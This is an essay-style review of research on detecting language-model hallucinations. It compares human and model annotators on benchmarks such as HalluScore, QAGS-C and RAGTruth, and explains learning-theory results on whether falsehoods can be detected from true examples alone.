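*Halluscoring 2026* (Alansari, Bouchekif and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2026 contest on Arabic questions that openly gave people and models different information. Thirteen teams entered. The final test for the main detection task used HalluScore, a collection of 827 questions that its creators chose partly because models consistently got them wrong. Two people labelled the 14,059 answers that 17 models gave to these questions, and they agreed almost perfectly, with a kappa between 0.94 and 0.98 for each model.

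They worked with a verified answer and supporting evidence in front of them. One question asks in which year the poet Nizar Qabbani graduated from Cairo University, and the model's answer is 1945. The verified answer is that he graduated from the University of Damascus in 1945. Anyone who sees both can tell that the model accepted a false premise, much as GPT-4 did with the crater on Mars. A detector that sees only the question and "In 1945" has to know where Qabbani studied. (One caption in the paper lists the verified answer among the detectors' inputs, but the task description and the organisers' own baseline systems use only the question and the model's answer.)

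The teams could train their detectors on labelled answers, which a later section covers, but the organisers limited them to models of 13 billion parameters and banned search. The best detector had an AUROC of 0.772 on new questions, and the best reached 0.767 when the new questions were answered by models that hadn't contributed to the training data. Both scores are well above chance, but they come from small models. The kappa of 0.94 was measured with the verified answer available, which the detectors didn't have, so comparing it with their scores would mostly show the effect of having that answer. Alansari and colleagues report no human score for judging the answers without it.

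In a second task, detectors scored higher when they had more information. Teams had to decide whether an answer was hallucinated and then pick the correct answer from six options. In one version the detector saw the options before giving its verdict, and in the other only afterward. The score combined the quality of the verdicts with the share of cases in which both the verdict and the chosen option were right. Seeing the options first raised the average team score from 73.1 to 77.5 on questions about Islam, and from 68.5 to 78.8 on a wider range of subjects. Detectors had the options when picking an answer in both versions, so the increase probably comes mainly from better verdicts.

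The organisers' baseline for this task was Fanar, a 9-billion-parameter Arabic model judging its own answers. Its score rose from 62.8 to 66.2 on the first set of questions and from 67.9 to 71.5 on the second. The six options included the right answer but didn't mark it, so Fanar still had to identify it, whereas the human annotators already knew which one was right.

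## How far human judgement can serve as the standard

Almost every score in the last section counts a judgement as correct if it matches a human label. A few wrong labels matter little when a detector is poor, but they limit how high a good one can score. If people mislabelled 9% of a test set, a detector that made no mistakes would score only 91%. So as models improve, it matters more who wrote the labels, what they could consult and how often they were wrong.

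### Reopening disputed labels

Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) re-examined two older sets of news summaries, QAGS-C and SummEval, in *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* Three experts had originally checked each summary for faithfulness errors, meaning claims its article didn't support. The researchers gave the same summaries to GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning off or at its minimum. Each model had to explain its verdict and quote the first unsupported words it found.

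Both models agreed with the original label on 82.55% of the 235 summaries in QAGS-C and 84.75% of the 1,600 in SummEval. Two of the researchers then rejudged all 41 disputed summaries in QAGS-C and the first 100 of the 242 in SummEval. They worked separately at first and agreed on 87.8% of the QAGS-C cases and 83% of the SummEval cases. The table shows how often the final verdict favoured the model or models that opposed the original label. Its counts are calculated from the published percentages.

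| Who opposed the label | QAGS-C | SummEval |
|---|---|---|
| Both models | 15 of 21 | 55 of 63 |
| Gemini only | 6 of 8 | 20 of 27 |
| GPT-5 Mini only | 1 of 12 | 3 of 10 |

The adjudicators overturned 22 labels in QAGS-C, about 9% of the whole set, and 78 of the 100 labels they reviewed in SummEval. Under the new QAGS-C labels, Gemini's accuracy rose from 87.66% to 96.17% and GPT-5 Mini's from 85.96% to 90.21%.

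Three-way agreement between the label and the two models rose by 6.38 percentage points on QAGS-C and by an estimated 7.62 on SummEval. For the SummEval estimate, the researchers assumed that the other 142 disputes would have had the same outcomes as the first 100. Agreement couldn't have fallen on this measure, because nobody rechecked labels that both models accepted. Any mistakes that the experts shared with both models therefore remain in the data. On QAGS-C, using a coin toss to decide the labels of the 21 summaries where both models disagreed with the original label would have raised agreement by about 4.5 points.

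The adjudicators tended to side with whoever reported an error, whether that was a model or the experts. When both models flagged a summary that the experts had passed, the adjudicators accepted the flag in 9 of 10 cases in QAGS-C and all 34 in SummEval. When both models passed a summary that the experts had flagged, the adjudicators sided with the models in 6 of 11 cases in QAGS-C and 21 of 29 in SummEval. GPT-5 Mini did badly when it disagreed with everyone else, mainly because it had usually passed a summary that the others had flagged.

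A quoted phrase is easy to check against an article, so the models may well have pointed to errors that the experts had missed. But the adjudicators also read the models' reasons, while the original labels came without any, and a fluent reason can persuade people even when it's weak. Atasoy and colleagues acknowledge that seeing the reasons can influence the verdict. They didn't measure how much, which would have required a second pair of adjudicators who saw only the article and the summary.

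The rule for settling ties also helped the models. If the two adjudicators still disagreed after discussing a case, a majority vote among the adjudicators, the original label and the two models decided it. When the models agreed, they always won, because one adjudicator's vote gave them three of the five. This could have decided at most 5 cases in QAGS-C and 17 in SummEval, so it doesn't explain most of the result. The study is reasonable evidence that some expert labels are wrong, but it doesn't establish how many.

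### Agreeing on where the error is

People agree less when they also have to mark which words are at fault. Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025), in *Real-World Summarization*, tested this on "highlights", short model-written advertisements for hotels. The annotators compared each highlight with the hotel's description and marked anything incorrect, misleading or impossible to check. The researchers recruited 124 online workers for 496 highlights and assigned two people to each.

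The table shows how closely a second group of people and two models matched the first group. Both F1 scores require the marked passages to overlap, but not to start and end at the same words. The stricter score also requires them to be marked with the same type of error.

| Compared with the first group | Longer texts, strict | Longer texts, loose | Shorter texts, strict | Shorter texts, loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
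| Second group of people | 0.199 | 0.340 | 0.106 | 0.284 |
| GPT-4o | 0.092 | 0.192 | 0.147 | 0.270 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.069 | 0.157 | 0.074 | 0.197 |

Schmidtová and colleagues conclude that no model reaches the human baseline. This holds for the longer texts, but on the shorter ones, by the strict measure, GPT-4o matched the first group of people better than the second group did. It marked about twice as many passages as the people did, which gave it more chances to match.

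The human baseline is a questionable standard because most of the workers weren't reading carefully. Each worker received two test items with glaring errors, such as a Dubai hotel with views across the Hudson River, and only 24% passed. Gemma 3 and OpenAI's o3-mini both passed. Experts at the hotel search company behind the study reviewed 60 of the passages that workers had marked as wrong and found no error in 32 of them. The researchers suspect that workers marked a detail as wrong when they couldn't quickly find it in a long description. They used the annotations anyway because they couldn't produce enough of their own.

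A model that scores below 0.199 could therefore be either less or more accurate than the workers. The trained annotators in AuthenHallu had a much higher F1 with one another (73.8 out of 100), but they only judged whole answers. Some of the difference must come from the task, since two careful readers can agree that a sentence is wrong and still mark different words.

Even good agreement with people can mislead, because a detector can achieve it without checking whether anything is true. About 20 people who had passed a test item judged each of a separate set of 120 highlights. The number of words a highlight shared with the description correlated at 0.63 with their judgements, close to the 0.67 of the best trained classifier. Counting shared words evidently tracks something that people respond to in these texts, but it can't distinguish "near the mall" from "not near the mall".

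### Specialists in their own fields

Hiring specialists is the obvious remedy for careless annotators, and *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) tested how well it works on long research reports written by models that search the literature. PhD-level specialists in subjects such as control theory and public health proposed questions in areas where they had published. They then chose the three resulting reports they felt most confident about and judged 40 claims from each.

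A quarter of the items the specialists judged were hidden tests with known answers. Four fifths of these tests were real sentences that the researchers had altered, for example by reversing cause and effect, dropping a qualification or citing the wrong source. The other fifth were narrow, correctly cited claims. The specialists knew there would be hidden tests and that their full payment depended on passing them.

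Working alone, the specialists judged 60.8% of the test claims correctly. If any verdict other than "supported" counted as catching an altered claim, a specialist who rejected every claim would have scored 80%. On the same assumption, the specialists caught between 51% and 76% of the planted errors, depending on how many of the true claims they judged correctly. That range is well below the experts' recall on ReaLMistake, but the tasks are very different. A claim in a research report can take hours to verify, and its source may be wrong or out of date.

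Huang and colleagues then changed the specialists' job. A model checked each claim, and when it disagreed with the current label, it had to submit its evidence. The specialist then decided which case was stronger. After four rounds with increasingly capable models, accuracy on the hidden claims reached 90.9%. The researchers conclude that experts are more reliable as auditors than as labellers working from scratch.

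This is close to what Atasoy and colleagues did, with the important difference that the right answers were known here. Reading a model's reasons evidently led to better labels. It's less clear that the specialists' own judgement improved, because accepting every proposal from an accurate model would also produce accurate labels.

A smaller study, *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues, 2026), suggests what specialists overlook when they judge a model's answers. Ten scientists and engineers questioned Mixtral 8x7B, an older open model, about papers they had written. The model could retrieve passages from the papers. The experts first commented freely on its answers, then reviewed them again with a checklist of possible errors.

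Without the checklist, all ten experts found places where the model had misunderstood their work. One had asked what a diffractive optic is, and the model's answer listed reflection, refraction, absorption and diffusion. The expert objected that such optics work by diffraction. A reader without that background would have had little reason to doubt the answer. But only one of the ten noticed invented citation details without the checklist. With it, eight did, according to the paper's table, though the text names only five.

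Knowing a subject doesn't make it easier to spot a wrong page number, because someone has to look it up. The checklist may have helped by telling the experts to check, but they were also reading the answers for a second time, which may have helped too. Martin-Boyle and colleagues counted how many experts found each kind of error, not what share of the errors the experts found, so the experts' recall can't be compared with a model's.

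### Search as part of the judgement

The model that challenged the specialists' labels could use a search engine, as could SAFE, a fact-checking system that Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024. SAFE breaks a long answer into separate claims, searches the web for each one and has a language model decide whether the results support it. Wei and colleagues compared its verdicts with those of crowd workers, and people sometimes cite this comparison as evidence that models check facts better than humans.

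The result reflects the search as well as the judgement, as it does when only one judge has a browser. If SAFE and a worker find different pages, they can disagree even if both read their pages without error, and an adjudicator who looks further will side with whoever found the better page.

The choice of source can also change SAFE's verdicts. *FactAlign* (2024) replaced SAFE's Google search with a search of Wikipedia. Across answers, the two versions' counts of supported claims correlated at 0.93, but their counts of unsupported claims correlated at 0.82. *FactAlign* treats this as a very small effect, which is fair for an overall factuality score. The effect matters more for finding errors, because a detector would flag the unsupported claims, and some of those may be true statements that Wikipedia doesn't cover.

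SAFE also does much worse on harder material. On the claims from research reports, it was 27.5 points less accurate than a newer system built by Huang and colleagues. SAFE checks claims against short search extracts, while the newer system reads the documents and generates follow-up questions about them. The systems also differ in other ways, so this difference may not explain the whole gap.

### Readers with nothing to look up

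Most people who use a chatbot are not specialists and don't check every answer. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how well such readers can tell right answers from wrong ones. They recruited 301 people in the United States, showed each person 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. The table compares the AUROC of these estimates, when people saw the models' ordinary explanations, with the AUROC of the models' own confidence.

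| Answers judged | Readers | Model's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.589 | 0.751 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.602 | 0.746 |
| GPT-4o mini, trivia | 0.592 | 0.781 |

The trivia row directly compares human judgement with the model's judgement of its own answers. The researchers measured GPT-4o mini's confidence by showing it its own answer, asking whether the answer was true and recording the probability it gave to "true". People judged the same answers and were told not to look anything up. The model separated its right answers from its wrong ones much better than the people did.

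The size of the gap is less certain. The researchers picked questions so that the model's confidence was spread evenly from low to high. Models are usually confident about most of their answers, and confidence probably separates right answers from wrong ones less well when it varies less. The readers also saw an explanation written to defend the answer, which may have made wrong answers harder to doubt.

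The readers seem to have had little knowledge of their own with which to judge the explanation. In the multiple-choice experiments, they also answered the questions themselves, and they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. On the questions where they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. People who rated themselves as knowledgeable about a topic were no better at judging the model's answers.

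Readers relied on how the answer sounded. In a second set of experiments, the researchers varied the length of the explanation and how sure it sounded. Readers trusted longer explanations more, but were no better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. Their average AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when they saw only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure".

Wording can also help readers judge a model's answers. Steyvers and colleagues looked at cases in which the wording happened to match the model's confidence, with hesitant phrases for doubtful answers and firm ones for confident answers. Readers told right answers from wrong ones better in these cases than with the ordinary explanations, but mostly by picking up the model's own uncertainty. In the multiple-choice experiments, the readers' own answers did not become more accurate.

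Outside an experiment, people may not know how many errors they miss. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) surveyed chatbot users and found that 68% believed they had encountered a hallucination and 14% weren't sure. Of those who believed they had, 58% said they recognised it by the poor quality of the content. People can spot clumsy errors this way, but not a well-written false dissertation title.

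### People and chatbots rating themselves

People can also misjudge their own answers, so a fair test of self-judgement needs a human comparison. In *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025) compared people with chatbots in five studies between late 2023 and March 2025. They used free versions of ChatGPT, Google's Bard and its successor Gemini, and two Claude models. People and chatbots answered the same questions and rated their confidence in each answer. In three of the studies, both groups also estimated their total score before and after the task.

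Carnegie Mellon University's press release on this work, *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, reports that "only the humans appeared able to adjust expectations" after a task. The best support for this comes from a drawing game with 20 sketches. Gemini predicted that it would identify 10, identified fewer than one on average, and afterwards estimated that it had identified more than 14. People identified 12.4 on average, and their estimates became more accurate after they played.

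The other studies' results are more mixed. In a trivia game with 22 questions, people's estimates of their own scores didn't improve. They were off by an average of 3.5 questions before the game and 3.7 after it. Claude Sonnet's average error fell from 2.2 to 1.4 and Claude Haiku's from 2.5 to 2.1. Haiku improved in both studies that included it. Across all 24 comparisons of this kind, the chatbots' estimates were more accurate than people's in 13, less accurate in 7 and about the same in 4.

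A good estimate of a total score doesn't require finding any errors. Someone who answers two-option questions at random and predicts a score of 50% will be nearly right, but won't know which answers are wrong. Confidence ratings for single answers measure error detection more directly. In the trivia game, their AUROC was 0.50 for people, 0.57 for ChatGPT, 0.62 for Gemini, 0.65 for Sonnet and 0.48 for Haiku.

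People scored 0.50 on obscure questions, such as whether more or fewer than 75 baseball players hit exactly one home run in 2024. They got 11.5 of the 22 right, about what guessing would give, and people can't tell which of their guesses are right. The score therefore doesn't show that people can't recognise their own mistakes. In the drawing game, where they often did know the answer, their AUROC was 0.79 and ChatGPT's was 0.76. Both the human and the machine results depend heavily on whether the judge knew the subject, as did the results when models judged popular and obscure facts.

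### Which people each comparison concerns

"Human performance" means something different in each of these studies, and a result for one group says little about the others.

| Study | People | What they had to go on |
|---|---|---|
| Atasoy and colleagues | Expert annotators, then two researchers | The article; the researchers also saw the labels and the models' reasons |
| Schmidtová and colleagues | Crowd annotators | The hotel description |
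| Huang and colleagues | Specialists in their own fields | The research literature, then also a model's evidence |
| Martin-Boyle and colleagues | Experts judging answers about their own papers | Their knowledge of the papers, then also a checklist |
| SAFE | Crowd annotators | A comparison with a model that could search |
| Steyvers and colleagues | Lay readers | The model's answer and explanation |
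| Cash and colleagues | Lay people judging their own answers | Mostly memory and guesswork |

Of these studies, only Steyvers and colleagues had people and a model judge the same factual answers without looking anything up, and the model did better. The people were not specialists, and none of the studies gave specialists the same test.

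## What learning theory proves about labelled errors

Labelling errors takes a lot of work, and the people who do it make mistakes, as the disputed news summaries showed. True statements are easier to collect, because encyclopedias and textbooks are full of them. But learning theory, the mathematical study of what algorithms can learn from examples, shows that in general a detector cannot learn to spot falsehoods from true statements alone, even with unlimited time. It becomes possible if the detector also sees falsehoods marked as false. These proofs concern an idealised task that differs a lot from checking a chatbot's answer.

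### The detection game

The set-up comes from a game that E. Mark Gold devised in 1967 to study how a learner could work out a language from example sentences. Theorists adapted it to hallucination detection in 2025. The true statements form a set K. The detector is given a numbered list of candidate sets, L₁, L₂, L₃ and so on, that includes K, but not K's position on the list. The list may be infinite (a countable collection, in mathematical terms). The detector can check whether a given statement belongs to a given candidate.

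The language model is another set, G, which contains every statement the model can produce. The detector can check whether a statement is in G. The model hallucinates if G contains even one statement outside K.

An adversary reveals true statements one at a time, in any order and possibly with repeats, but must eventually reveal every true statement. After each one, the detector outputs whether the model hallucinates. The detector succeeds "in the limit" if all its answers are right from some step onwards. That step can depend on the set of true statements and the order in which they are revealed, and nobody has to know when it has been reached.

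### Detecting is as hard as identifying

In Gold's original game, the learner has to name K, and its guesses must eventually settle on the right candidate. The two games are equally hard, since a list of candidates allows identification from true statements if and only if it allows detection.

If some algorithm can identify K, a detector can run it on the true statements as they arrive. At step t, the detector takes the algorithm's current guess and searches the first t entries of a master list of all possible statements for one that the model can produce but the guess excludes. If it finds one, it reports that the model hallucinates. Eventually the guess is always K. After that, the search finds nothing if the model produces only true statements. If the model can produce a falsehood, that falsehood has a place in the list, say the 5,000th, and the search finds it at every step once the guess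 has settled and t has reached 5,000.

To prove the other direction, suppose a detector works for every possible G, and a learner uses it to identify K. The learner can rule out a candidate that lacks some true statement once that statement appears. But it can't rule out a candidate that contains all of K plus some falsehoods this way, because every true statement fits it. So the learner runs the detector on each candidate as though it were a language model's output, and the detector must eventually classify any candidate that contains falsehoods as hallucinating.

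At each step, the learner picks the earliest candidate on the list that fits everything seen so far and that the detector currently passes. Only finitely many candidates come before K, and each eventually fails one of these two tests permanently. K always fits, and the detector passes it from some step onward, so the learner settles on K.

This second proof needs a detector that works for every G, including sets that no real language model would produce. A detector built for one model doesn't have to meet that standard.

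### Which kinds of facts allow it

In 1980 Dana Angluin worked out exactly which lists allow identification, and because identification and detection are equivalent, the same condition applies to detection. Each candidate L must have a tell-tale, a finite set T of statements from L such that no other candidate contained in L includes all of T. A learner that has seen all of T can guess L without the risk that the truth is a smaller candidate contained in L, whose statements would never contradict the guess.

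Suppose the candidates are the multiples of 1, the multiples of 2, the multiples of 3 and so on. The multiples of 1 include every number, so no true example can rule that candidate out. But the list still meets Angluin's condition. The number 6 is a tell-tale for the multiples of 6, because the other candidates that contain it (the multiples of 1, 2 and 3) are all larger. The learner can guess the multiples of the smallest number it has seen, which will eventually be right.

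A detector can also spot errors about some real facts without seeing any labelled errors. Everyone has exactly one birthday, so one complete set of birthdays can't be a proper subset of another. A detector that has seen a person's true birthday can therefore reject the other 364 dates. Open-ended facts are harder, because seeing any number of real book titles doesn't prove that some other title is invented.

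One list that fails the condition contains the sets {1}, {1, 2}, {1, 2, 3} and so on, plus the infinite set of all whole numbers from 1 up. The infinite set has no tell-tale, because any finite set of its members has a largest number, m, and so fits inside {1, …, m}, which is also on the list and is smaller than the infinite set.

Suppose the model can produce every number, so that it hallucinates unless K is the set of all numbers. The adversary shows 1 repeatedly until the detector declares that the model hallucinates. The detector must eventually do so, because an endless run of 1s is a legitimate way to reveal the set {1}. The adversary then repeats 2 until the detector declares a hallucination again, then 3, and so on. Every number eventually appears, so K is the set of all numbers and the model never hallucinated, but the detector declared infinitely many times that it did.

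Allowing a detector to make some mistakes doesn't solve the problem. In *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026) let a text generator keep making errors forever, as long as their long-run share stays within a limit. They don't study detectors, but the same relaxation fails in the number example. Suppose a detector is guaranteed to be wrong at most 10% of the time in the long run. The adversary can stay on each number n until "hallucinates" makes up 89% of all the verdicts so far. This must happen eventually, or the guarantee would fail for {1, …, n}. Every number still appears eventually, so those verdicts are all wrong and the guarantee fails anyway. The same argument rules out any guarantee below 50%, and a detector can achieve 50% by alternating its verdicts without looking at anything.

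### Adding falsehoods marked as false

The adversary now reveals every possible statement, true and false, each with a correct label. The detector declares a hallucination once it has seen a statement labelled false that the model can produce. If the model produces only true statements, no such statement exists, so the detector never raises a false alarm. If the model can produce a falsehood, the adversary will reveal it, labelled false, at some finite step, and every verdict from then on is right. In the number example, if K is {1, 2, 3}, the detector reaches its final verdict as soon as it sees any number above 3.

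This works for every countable list. The rule uses neither the list of candidates nor the statements labelled true. Gold had already proved a similar result for his own game. A learner that sees every example with its label can identify K from any countable list, as *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) recounts.

But the rule only checks whether the model can produce a statement that someone has already marked false, without learning what falsehoods have in common. Detectors trained on collections such as RAGTruth have to generalise from labelled errors to new ones, and the proof gives no reason to think they will succeed.

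### Single answers and limited labels

The verdict in the game is about whether a model as a whole ever states falsehoods, and we already know that every chatbot now in use sometimes does. A user wants to know whether a particular answer is true.

The impossibility result doesn't hold for a single answer. A detector can call the answer false until it appears in the stream of true statements, and true afterwards. If the answer is true, it will eventually appear, and the detector will be right from then on. If it's false, it will never appear, so the detector will always be right. The same method works for any finite set of answers, because the detector can wait for all of them to appear. It would be useless in practice, since it calls every true statement false until that statement appears. But because the method exists, the theorem doesn't show that judging a particular answer requires labelled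 errors.

The guarantee also sets no limit on how many labelled examples are needed. *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning* (2026) contrasts identification in the limit, where the number of examples may depend on the target and on their order, with the finite samples of ordinary learning theory. In the labelled game, the adversary can withhold the model's falsehoods for an arbitrarily long time. Random sampling makes such long delays unlikely. If 1% of a model's answers are wrong and someone labels 299 of them at random, the chance of finding at least one error is 1 − 0.99²⁹⁹, or about 95%. Finding one shows that the model makes errors, but it doesn't help much in judging whether the 300th answer is wrong.

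To judge new answers, a detector needs a general rule, and finite-sample theory can estimate how many labels it takes to find one. Suppose there are M possible rules and one of them is right. A bad rule that accepts more than a share c of falsehoods has a chance of at most (1 − c)ᴺ of rejecting all N labelled falsehoods in a random sample. This is less than e^(−cN), so the chance that any bad rule survives is below δ if

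N ≥ (1/c) ln(M/δ)

With a million rules and c and δ both at 5%, about 340 labelled falsehoods are enough. The detector would also need true examples to eliminate rules that reject everything. The calculation assumes that one of the rules is right and that future falsehoods resemble the labelled ones.

*PAC Learning to Sample* (2026) uses a bound of nearly the same form, with 2M in place of M, in a method that gets its negative examples without human labels. The method starts with a guess broad enough to include everything true and far more that is false. Random samples from it are almost certainly false, so the learner can treat them as negative examples, narrow the guess and repeat. This wouldn't work with a good language model's answers, because most of them are true, and treating them all as errors would train a detector to flag true answers as false.

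### Who supplies the labels

The theorists who proved the two results see them as support for training with human feedback, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses people's ratings of a model's answers to train it. But the proof requires only that the labels be correct, so they could equally come from a database, a search engine or another model. A person who labels from memory may be wrong, in which case the guarantee no longer applies.

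*Language Generation in the Limit* (2025) studies learners that can query whether a particular statement belongs to the true set. A detector that can do this could query each statement on the master list in turn, which would give it the labelled stream that the positive proof requires. It could save effort by querying only statements that the model can produce. A reliable fact-checker with a search engine does roughly this for factual questions.

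Information other than labels can also overcome the impossibility. *Differentially Private Language Generation and Identification in the Limit* (2026) describes a result by Peng, Saberi and Velegkas about computational traces, which are records of the steps a program takes to accept a statement. With these traces, a learner can identify any language that a Turing machine (a standard mathematical model of a computer) accepts. Detection is then possible if the detector can still check which statements belong to each candidate language. *Language Identification with Succinct Machine-Independent Traces* (2026) replaces the program's steps with a short code and allows a limited number of mistakes in each trace. Traces make sense for grammatical sentences and calculations, but it is less clear what the trace would be for a fact such as someone's birthplace.

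Chatbots also learn from negative examples, including answers that people have rated as bad and many web pages that correct popular myths. The impossibility result therefore doesn't apply to them and can't explain why GPT-4 missed most of the errors in ReaLMistake.

### Wrong labels and missing directions

One wrong label can defeat the detection rule. If a true statement that the model can produce is labelled false, the detector will report a hallucination forever. Other rules can't always avoid this problem. Suppose the candidate sets of true statements include K and K plus one extra statement, x, and the model can produce everything in the larger set. x appears only once, labelled true. The model hallucinates if that label is wrong and doesn't if it is right, but the detector receives the same stream either way. Repeated labelling solves this if every statement keeps reappearing and only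 finitely many labels are wrong in total, because a majority vote on each statement eventually comes out right.

Li and colleagues studied a signal weaker than a label. Their learner sees pairs of statements, one true and one false, without being told which is which, such as "Paul Mounsey was born in Scotland" and "Paul Mounsey was born in Ireland". Every true statement must appear in some pair. The paper covers identification and generation but not detection. However, by the first half of the equivalence proof, an algorithm that identifies K from pairs also gives a detector.

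An easy problem can become impossible when each true statement is paired with a false one and nothing shows which is which. Suppose the true statements are either a₁, a₂, a₃, … or b₁, b₂, b₃, …, with no overlap. One statement known to be true would identify the correct list, but the pairs {a₁, b₁}, {a₂, b₂}, … fit both possibilities equally well. If a model produces only a-statements, no detector can tell from these pairs whether its output is all true or all false.

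In other cases, a learner can tolerate more errors in pairs than in a stream of supposedly true statements. Suppose every statement is true except one, s. Each correct pair must then contain s, so the learner can find s by counting how many pairs leave out each statement, despite any finite number of wrong pairs. In the stream, a single wrong example is enough to hide s, because the adversary can then show every statement.

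Li and colleagues also worked out exactly when identification survives up to k wrong pairs:

- If neither of two candidates contains the other, together they must cover all statements, and they must share at least 2k + 1 of them.
- Each candidate needs a finite tell-tale set, and every smaller candidate inside it must lack at least 2k + 1 members of that set.

The factor of 2 appears because the adversary can build a stream that breaks the rules k times under each of two candidates. When k is 0, the second requirement is Angluin's condition. No such guarantee holds if the number of wrong pairs can grow without limit, even as slowly as the logarithm of the logarithm of the number of pairs. At that rate there would be about three wrong pairs in the first billion, far fewer than human labellers would produce.

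These are worst cases, in which an adversary places every mistake where it does the most harm. Random mistakes do much less damage, and *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) treats deliberate poisoning and noise as separate problems for this reason. If each label has the same chance η of being flipped, a detector with a true error rate of e appears to have an error rate of η + (1 − 2η)e. With 9% of labels flipped, detectors with true error rates of 10% and 20% appear to have error rates of 17.2% and 25.4%, but the better detector still ranks first if there are enough labels.

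Human mistakes fall between these extremes because they are neither malicious nor random. The hotel annotators seem to have marked details they couldn't find quickly, so a detector trained on their labels could learn to mark similar details.

Theorists have studied false examples more thoroughly for models that generate text. Mehrotra, Velegkas and colleagues (2025), in *Language Generation with Infinite Contamination*, proved that generation remains possible for every countable list of infinite languages if the share of contaminated examples tends to zero, and that it can fail otherwise. Li and Zhang (2026), in *Characterizing the Effect of Noise in Language Generation in the Limit*, studied a stronger guarantee, in which the generator must succeed by a deadline that doesn't depend on the order of the examples. Under this guarantee, a single false example makes generation impossible for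 some collections of languages that are too large to list, but any larger finite number does no further harm. Neither result transfers directly to detection, because a detector has to deal with everything a model can produce, while a generator can keep to a narrow range of safe statements.

### Writing errors and recognising them

The proofs so far don't cover how often a model makes errors. Kalai and colleagues connect a model's error rate to its ability to tell valid statements from errors. Their result is about base models, which have been trained to imitate a large body of text but not yet trained on ratings or rewards. They assume that this text contains no errors.

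They imagine a test called Is-It-Valid. Half of its items are valid statements drawn from the same source as the training text, and half are errors chosen uniformly at random from a set E of plausible errors. The base model becomes a judge by accepting any statement to which it gives a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors in the set. If V is the set of valid statements, then

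error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate when judging − |V|/|E| − δ

The term δ measures miscalibration as the difference between the share of the model's output above the threshold and the share of the training text above it. Kalai and colleagues argue that δ should be small after ordinary training, because otherwise the model could fit the text better just by scaling some of its probabilities up or down.

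The proof is short. Half the test statements are valid and half are errors, so the judge's error rate is the average of the share of errors it accepts and the share of valid statements it rejects.

1. Each error that the judge accepts has a probability above 1/|E| of appearing in the model's writing. The share of errors accepted is therefore no greater than the probability that the model writes one of them.
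2. The share of valid text that the judge rejects is at most δ more than the probability that the model writes something the judge would reject.
3. Such writing consists of errors and valid statements. Each of these valid statements has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so together they contribute at most |V|/|E|.

Adding these up gives the model's total probability of writing an error, plus |V|/|E| and δ, and rearranging gives the bound.

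A question about a birthday has 364 wrong dates and two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know", so the middle term in the bound for questions is 2/364, or about 0.5%. If the judge is wrong on 10% of the test and δ is 1%, the model must answer wrongly at least 18% of the time.

This bound works in only one direction, since a model that judges well may still write many errors. The test also uses random errors, so it doesn't measure self-judgement as earlier sections have used the term. The judge accepts any error that the model gives a high enough probability, so it will miss the individual errors that the model is most likely to write. Similarly, token probabilities barely distinguished self-consistent errors from correct answers.

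Some facts, such as birthdays, can't be worked out from other facts. Kalai and colleagues estimate how often a base model will get these wrong from the singleton rate, the share of training examples whose fact appears only once. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The full bound subtracts (35 + 6 ln N)/√N from this figure, where N is the number of training examples. This correction matters more in small collections, since it is 12 percentage points for a million examples but 1.5 for 100 million.

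Labelled errors don't help much with facts like birthdays unless they concern the same fact. Labels on other people's birthdays contain no information about Mounsey's. Even a label that marks one date as wrong for him leaves 364 possibilities, whereas a single true statement gives the date. Labelled falsehoods were powerful in the detection game because every falsehood eventually appeared with a label. A detector with a limited supply of labels has to rely on patterns, which birthdays don't have.

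*No Free Lunch* (Wu et al., 2025) also proves limits on learning to generate without hallucinating, which hold even if all the training data are true. Wu and colleagues overcome these limits by assuming that the facts belong to a class of finite VC dimension. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of statements that the class can label true or false in every possible combination. This assumption suits facts that follow a rule, such as the spelling of plurals, but for birthdays the dimension grows with the number of people.

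Kalai and colleagues argue that generating valid text is harder than judging it, while in Gold's framework generation seems easier. Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan proved in 2024 that, for any countable list of infinite languages, a learner given only true examples can eventually generate new true statements, although identification and detection are often impossible. The two results use different standards for generation. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's generator may keep to a tiny part of the language. Mehrotra and colleagues give the example of a program that counts as generating English by writing "I generated 1", "I generated 2" and so on. A base model has to match the whole range of its training text, including facts that rarely appear in it.

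A model can avoid errors by answering a narrower range of questions. Kalai and colleagues describe one that answers a fixed set of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator and otherwise replies "I don't know". It never hallucinates, and they conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models.

The labels that developers use after this first stage often discourage such caution. Of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine score "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer, so a guess can raise a model's score but never lower it. They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A model with a probability p of being right then expects p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) points from answering, which is above zero only when p is greater than t. At a threshold of 90%,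 the penalty for a wrong answer is 9 points. At 75% it should be 3, though the paper prints 2.

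## Detectors trained on errors marked by people

A detector is useful outside the learning-theory proofs only if it can judge statements that nobody has marked. The usual way to build one is to fine-tune an existing language model, that is, to train it further on passages in which people have marked the errors.

### From marks to training targets

Much of this work relies on one collection, *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024). It contains 17,790 answers from six models from 2023, which were all given the same 2,965 tasks, each with a source text. The models had to answer an everyday question from three retrieved passages, describe a business from its database entry and reviews, or summarise a news article. Two annotators with degrees in English, communications or similar subjects compared each answer with its source and marked the words that the source did not support. They agreed on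 91.8% of whole answers and 78.8% of marked passages, and answers received a third review when the marks differed considerably.

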